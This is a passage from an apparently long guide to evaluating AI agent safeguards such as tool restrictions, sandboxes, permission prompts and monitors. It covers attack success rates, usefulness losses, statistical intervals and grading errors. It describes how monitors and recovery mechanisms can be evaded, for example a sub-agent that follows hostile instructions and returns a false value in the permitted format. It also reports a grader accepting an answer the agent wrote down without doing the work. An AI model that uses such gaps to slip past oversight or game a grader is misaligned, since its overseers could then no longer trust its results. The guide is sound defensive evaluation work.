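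The remaining seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy, because six required writing to a protected system location and one needed a file from a blocked website. Leaving these seven out lowers the range of losses from 7.1–18.3 points to 2.4–13.5 points. Evaluators should report both ranges, because the first shows what an operator with this workload would lose and the second is a better measure of how well the agent copes with restrictions.

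Scoring programs may also need changes. On one task, agents built a working copy of the database program SQLite in their own workspace, but the scoring program checked only the usual system location and failed every run. After the researchers corrected the check, the success rate under the strictest policy was 80.6%, compared with 97.2% without restrictions. The opposite error occurred in 13 runs of the task with the blocked file. The task was impossible without that file, but the agent wrote down the expected answer and the scoring program accepted it.

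The same experiment gives some idea of the upkeep an approved list of internet domains needs. The benchmark's own solutions used 30 domains, and 21 of them were not on the list. Only one task became impossible solely because a domain was missing. Approving all 21 would mostly let the agent avoid finding another source, and it would give an untrusted agent 21 more places to send data. Counting requested exceptions therefore overstates how many the work requires.

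*Permission Denied* measures how much restrictions reduce useful work but not how much safety they add, so its results can't show whether the strictest policy is on the safety-usefulness frontier.

### Removing tools from a coding agent

Some restrictions seem to cost very little. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, removed tools from Claude Code and ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard programming tasks, each of which the benchmark's annotators expected to take a person at least an hour:

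| Setting | Tasks completed, of 45 |
|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 36, 35, 35 |
| File-editing tools removed, two runs | 36, 37 |
| Shell removed, one run | 34 |

Every result is within one task of the results with all tools. But removing the editing tools hardly restricted the agent, because it could still edit files through the shell. This setting shows that a tool can be redundant, but it gives no evidence about an agent that can't change files.

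Without a shell, the agent could not run commands or test its changes. It still completed 34 tasks, but its median amount of reasoning roughly doubled, perhaps because it had to work out results it would normally have checked. The sample is small, so even a loss of five tasks with no gains would not have been statistically significant against a single control run. The finding also covers only changes to existing code. Some other tasks, such as restarting a web server, require a shell or an equivalent tool.

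Liu and Han also found a reason to distrust some measurements of how much useful work network limits prevent. In early runs with internet access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix for the bug in 312 of 439 attempts. They passed 96% of the scored attempts in which they found the fix, compared with 71% of those in which they never used the network. An evaluator who closed the network would see the success rate fall and might count the whole difference as lost usefulness, even though much of it came from losing access to the answers. Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts, so the size of this error depends on the model. Evaluators can avoid the error by using tasks without a published solution.

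### Helping the agent recover from a refusal

The same restriction can prevent much more or much less useful work depending on what the agent can do after a refusal. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *APPA*. Their system, APPA, labels data by who may read it and how far the agent may trust it. Once the agent has read something, the label limits what the agent may do next. For example, checking a confidential employee record could stop it from sending a routine update to all staff, even if the update didn't mention the record.

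APPA gives the agent two main ways to deal with such limits. When APPA refuses a call, it offers *remedy plans*, such as completing a missing step or obtaining approval for that one call. The agent can also open a *child branch*, a temporary copy of itself that reads the sensitive material. The branch can return a result to the main agent in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list, without passing on everything it read.

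Kravchenko and colleagues removed each mechanism in turn and ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 20 office scenarios, for a total of 200 runs per version:

| Version | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 90.5% | 33% |
| Full APPA | 88% | 0% |
| Without child branches | 56.5% | 0% |
| Without remedy plans | 35% | 0% |

The agent completed fewer than half as many tasks without remedy plans. An evaluator who looked only at attack success would miss this and conclude that neither recovery mechanism mattered. The two losses, 31.5 and 53 points, don't measure separate shares of APPA's usefulness, because the mechanisms can depend on each other. Measuring their interaction would require a version with both removed.

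The size of these losses probably depends partly on the benchmark. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the 20 scenarios to exercise APPA's mechanisms, so recovery would probably matter less in ordinary work. They also describe the comparison as exploratory, and they ran the full system earlier than the reduced versions. On AgentThreatBench, an outside benchmark, full APPA again had no successful attacks, but its task completion rate was 14 to 23 points lower than that of an undefended agent under standard prompts. Some of that loss occurred because the scoring rejected correct answers that lacked an exact phrase.

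Recovery can also create new risks. A child branch that follows hostile instructions can return a false value in the permitted format, and the format check won't catch it. An approval step is only as safe as the person or model that approves. Whenever evaluators add a recovery mechanism, they should rerun the attacks and let the red team use the mechanism in them.

ToolFence uses a rule-based monitor to refuse calls that the user's request doesn't cover, and a separate reviewing model that can grant permissions a legitimate task needs but the first set left out. The monitor mainly provides security and the grants mainly preserve usefulness, although a mistaken grant would weaken security. A third component reuses the form of earlier grants without reusing details such as a payee's name. Li and colleagues report that it halved the number of calls to the reviewing model while attack success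 stayed near zero. A table of attack rates would not show this reduction in model calls.

### Fewer prompts and more pull requests

A restriction can also save work. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts when Claude Code runs inside a sandbox, because the agent no longer has to ask before taking actions within the sandbox's limits. An operator who counted only blocked tasks would miss this benefit.

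Human review time may fall by less than 84%, because the remaining prompts may be harder to judge. Suppose 84 of every 100 prompts are easy and take three seconds each, while the other 16 take twenty seconds each. Removing the easy ones saves 44% of the time. The sandbox also removes whatever protection those prompts provided. Anthropic's own studies suggest that busy users catch few dangerous commands, so the loss may be minor, but evaluators would have to measure it with attack runs.

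Anthropic has also reported that users of auto mode open about 25% more pull requests. This is the company's own observational result, and it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their mode, and people who already produced more work may have been more likely to choose auto mode. Suppose heavy users open ten pull requests a month and light users open five, whichever mode they use. If half of auto-mode users but only a fifth of manual users are heavy users, the averages are 7.5 and 6. Auto-mode users would then open 25% more pull requests even though the mode had no effect.

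Differences in the type of work could produce the same pattern. Someone might choose auto mode for a series of small, routine changes and manual approval for one difficult change to a payment system. The number of pull requests also doesn't show whether colleagues accepted them or had to spend longer reviewing them.

Random assignment would give much better evidence. Anthropic could turn auto mode on by default for a randomly chosen half of new users and compare the two halves, including users who later changed the setting. Comparing only those who kept the default would bring back self-selection. The study should measure accepted work rather than pull requests opened, and also report the time people spent on prompts and review.

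## Run enough trials and report what a reader needs

In the worked example, 30 of 200 attacks succeeded with both safeguards on, an attack success rate of 15%. A second set of 200 attacks, written the same way, would probably give a different count, and so might the same 200 attacks run again. Evaluators express this uncertainty with a *95% interval*, a range calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. Here the interval is about 11% to 21%.

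### Margins for contributions and interactions

A contribution is the difference between two measured rates, so the uncertainty in both affects it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for language-model evaluations. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent runs:

(standard error)² = *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

To get the uncertainty of a difference between independent rates, evaluators add the squared standard errors, take the square root and multiply by 1.96. With 200 separate attack runs in each configuration, the worked example gives:

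| Quantity | Estimate in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction's contribution when added last | 15 | ± 8 |
| Monitoring's contribution when added last | 25 | ± 8 |
| Restriction's Shapley share | 27.5 | ± 6 |
| Interaction | −25 | ± 12 |

The Shapley share and the interaction both use all 800 runs, but the interaction's margin of error is twice as wide. With two safeguards, the Shapley share of one is the average of its contribution alone and its contribution when added to the other. The interaction is the difference between those two contributions, which has the same margin of error as their sum. The Shapley share is half that sum, so its margin is half as wide.

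Detecting an interaction therefore takes more runs than detecting a contribution of the same size. With variation like that in the example, evaluators would need about 265 attack runs per configuration for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point contribution from a safeguard added last. They would need about 580 to detect a 10-point interaction and about 2,300 to detect a 5-point one. Interactions are often smaller than the contributions they modify, which makes the difference in runs larger in practice.

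The test of whether two safeguards miss the same attacks also has this problem. With both safeguards on, the earlier mixes of attacks gave success rates of 21% and 9%, where independence predicted 15%. With 200 separate runs per configuration, neither difference from the prediction would be statistically significant. Finding "no significant departure from independence" in a test of this size is therefore very weak evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

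### Small samples and zero successes

A result of zero successes also needs an interval. If the true success rate were 1.5%, all 200 attacks would still fail about 5% of the time, because 0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 1.5%. For *n* runs without a success, this limit is roughly 3/*n*, so evaluators need about 3,000 such runs to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

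The simple formula fails here because it gives a margin of error of zero when no attack succeeds. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated test sets of 3 to 100 items. At small sizes, only Bayesian intervals and *Wilson intervals*, which adjust for small samples, included the true rate about as often as they should. The earlier range of 9% to 30% for Anthropic's 17% miss rate is a Wilson interval. With 52 cases, changing one verdict would move the rate by almost two percentage points.

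Results for each class of attack have wider intervals than the overall result. In the example, 5 of 50 removable and visible attacks got past the monitor, a rate of 10% with an interval of about 4% to 21%. Evaluators who need a precise figure for one class should write more attacks of that class.

### Pairing the same attacks

The margins above assume that each configuration had its own attacks. If evaluators run the same attacks in every configuration, as they should, they can compare the outcomes attack by attack. Suppose these were the outcomes for the 200 attacks with the monitor on:

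| | Succeeds with restriction on | Fails with restriction on |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with restriction off | 24 | 36 |
| Fails with restriction off | 6 | 134 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 42 attacks whose outcome changed. If the restriction made no difference, each would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and a split as uneven as 36 to 6 would occur about three times in a million. Pairing also narrows the margin of error on the 15-point contribution from 8 points to 6, because some attacks are hard in both configurations and their difficulty no longer adds to the uncertainty. Miller recommends pairing wherever possible because it improves precision without requiring more trials.

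The same approach works for interactions. Evaluators score each attack 1 or 0 in all four configurations, calculate that attack's interaction, and use the spread of these values to find the margin.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* tested its sandbox by switching it on and off, and all 45 commands whose outcome changed did so in the same direction. By McNemar's test, the probability of a split that uneven by chance is about 6 in 100 trillion. But the comparison removed the approval rule along with the sandbox, and a significance test can't separate their effects.

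### Attacks that resemble each other

Red teams often write several versions of one attack or try many attacks on one task. Outcomes within such a *cluster* tend to be alike, so the runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs. If 200 attacks cover 20 tasks, ten on each, and outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the attacks provide only about as much information as 54 independent ones. The interval around the 15% would be almost twice as wide.

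Miller found an even larger effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Correcting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error. Evaluators often omit such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. If so, the correct confidence intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can do the calculation.

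Clustering can also change a conclusion about a safeguard. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed BARBICAN's memory of known attack patterns, 258 decisions became wrong and 206 became right. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.018, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. When they grouped near-identical prompts, which reduced the 25,000 prompts to 21,807 groups, the p-value rose to 0.09 and the difference was no longer significant.

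The Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each, shows how much clustering affects the upper limit on the success rate when no attempt succeeds. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, zero successes would give a limit of about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at each scenario always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 attempts and the limit would be about 4%. The correct limit is presumably between these two.

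### Repeating the same run

An agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They ran each combination ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst runs for each combination.

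Runs still varied when the temperature was set to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness. In one pair, the model's first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical, but one run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. For typical variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine complete runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers account only for variation between runs on the same tasks, and using a different set of tasks would add more.

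A model that judges commands can be just as inconsistent. To test whether instructions alone would make models cautious, Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model decided what to do in 150 cases, five times per case, at temperature zero. Depending on the model, all five decisions agreed in 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. A model-based monitor may vary in the same way, and a single run would not reveal it.

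The results also depend on how evaluators combine the repetitions. Claude Opus 5 did not carry out the harmless action in 18 of 150 calls (12.0%), but when evaluators took a majority vote over the five repetitions of each case, that fell to 1 of 30 cases (3.3%). The lower rate is relevant only to an operator who will also ask the model five times and take a vote; for one who will ask once, the relevant rate is 12.0%. In 16 of the 18 calls, the scoring software couldn't read the model's answer, so even the 12.0% rate is weak evidence of excessive caution.

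Jing also reports that the three models together permitted 94.7% of disguised dangerous commands, with an interval of 93.0% to 96.0%. That width would fit about 870 independent decisions, but the decisions came from 59 commands, each put to three models five times, so the interval is probably too narrow. As in the other figures, Jing counts a request for approval as permission, so the rate could be much lower if a person answered those requests.

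Evaluators with a fixed budget have to choose between running more attacks and repeating each attack more times. In an example from Miller, the chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If attacks vary like that, running 50 attacks four times each gives an interval about 40% wider than running 200 attacks once. New attacks are therefore usually a better use of the budget for estimating an average. Evaluators still need some repetitions to measure how much results vary, and many more to identify the best attack for an adaptive test.

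A useful control is to rerun a configuration unchanged. Liu and Han compared Claude Code with two other agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on the same models and tasks. On the 45 hard tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed both when they switched programs and when they reran the same one. With 45 tasks, they would have detected a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

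They also found that a significant result can disappear on repetition. With one DeepSeek model on the larger set, the three programs were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### Errors in grading

More runs don't help if the grading is wrong. Evaluators can judge harm by checking the state of the system after the run, such as whether the backups still exist, or by having a model read the record of what the agent did. Each method misses harm that the other finds.

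*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) uses a script to check the final state for specific damage and a model to look for unsafe attempts that changed nothing. The paper also reports how often the model labeled a run safe when the script had found damage. For measuring attack success, the script's result should normally take priority, because a failed attempt isn't a success. But failed attempts help assign credit because they distinguish attacks that a safeguard stopped from attacks that the agent never made.

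Setia and Neekhra (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave a model judge read-only tools to inspect the system's state. In two test environments, a judge that read only the agent's record found 53% of confirmed harms. Adding a separate judge that inspected only the state raised this to 94%. In a third environment, the figures were 67% and 77%. A single judge given both kinds of evidence missed more harm than the judge that saw only the state. Evaluators should therefore use a separate judge for each kind of evidence. A person should resolve disagreements, because combining the judges' findings also combines their false alarms.

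The state check must cover the place where the harm would appear. Copying the database password changes nothing on the web server, so the evaluators need to control the machine that would receive it. They should also check for damage outside the test. When Jing first ran commands without protection, two of them reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A check after each case caught the deletion, and Jing restored the file and repeated the test without the risky commands.

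If a model does the grading, its errors change the measured rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = (true rate × share of successful attacks it recognises) + ((1 − true rate) × share of other runs it wrongly marks as successful)

Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly marks 5% of the other runs as successful attacks. In the worked example, the measured attack success rate would be 73% without safeguards and about 18% with both. The measured joint effect would be 55 percentage points instead of 65, and a configuration that stopped every attack would still appear to have a 5% attack success rate.

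Evaluators can estimate the judge's errors by having people grade a sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set graded by people with a large set graded only by a model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a judge's error rates to test whether the true failure rate exceeds a chosen limit. Researchers checked a random 20% of the model-graded runs for *SABER* (2026), the benchmark of software tasks that Wu and colleagues used.

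The sample should include runs from every configuration, because a judge may make more errors in some than in others. For example, it may grade a successful attack as failed when the transcript contains many "permission denied" messages. If the judge caught every successful attack without the restriction but only 70% with it, the measured restriction-only rate would be 28% instead of 40%. The restriction by itself would then appear to contribute 52 points instead of 40.

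### What the report should contain

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers a general checklist for tests of agents, including how to report them. An assessor who wants to know how much restriction and monitoring each contribute can use this more specific list:

| The report should state | Conclusion that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Which configurations the evaluators ran, including the one with no safeguards | That a safeguard prevented the attacks that failed, or that two safeguards overlap |
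| Results for each class of attack, with counts | That the comparison would hold for a different mix of attacks |
| How they disabled each safeguard, and what happened to the actions it used to handle | That the change in attack success came from that safeguard |
| Whether the red team adapted its attacks to each configuration, with its time, information and number of attempts | That the safeguards would withstand an untrusted agent that chooses its attack |
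| How many harmful and harmless actions reached the monitor, and how many its approval could release | That a better monitor would improve safety |
| Usefulness on the same honest tasks in every configuration | That the added safety is worth the lost work |
| Intervals, with the numbers of attacks, clusters and repetitions | That a difference is more than chance, or that zero successes means a very low rate |
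| How they graded harm, and how often a human check disagreed | That the measured rates reflect real harm |
| Who ran the test, wrote the attacks and tuned the safeguards | That someone without a stake in the result would have found the same |

Published studies often omit information about the monitor's input. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences and found none with a reported figure for the share of attacks among the inputs reaching a later stage. They recommend reporting that share, along with the number of inputs the stage could release and how many of those were harmless.

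Evaluators should also publish a file with one row per run, giving the attack, its class, the task, the configuration, the outcome and the layer that decided it. An assessor could use the file to recalculate the contributions and intervals, pair the attacks, group them by task, or apply a different mix of attacks. If publishing the attacks would help real attackers, the file can identify each one by a code number instead, which is enough for these calculations.
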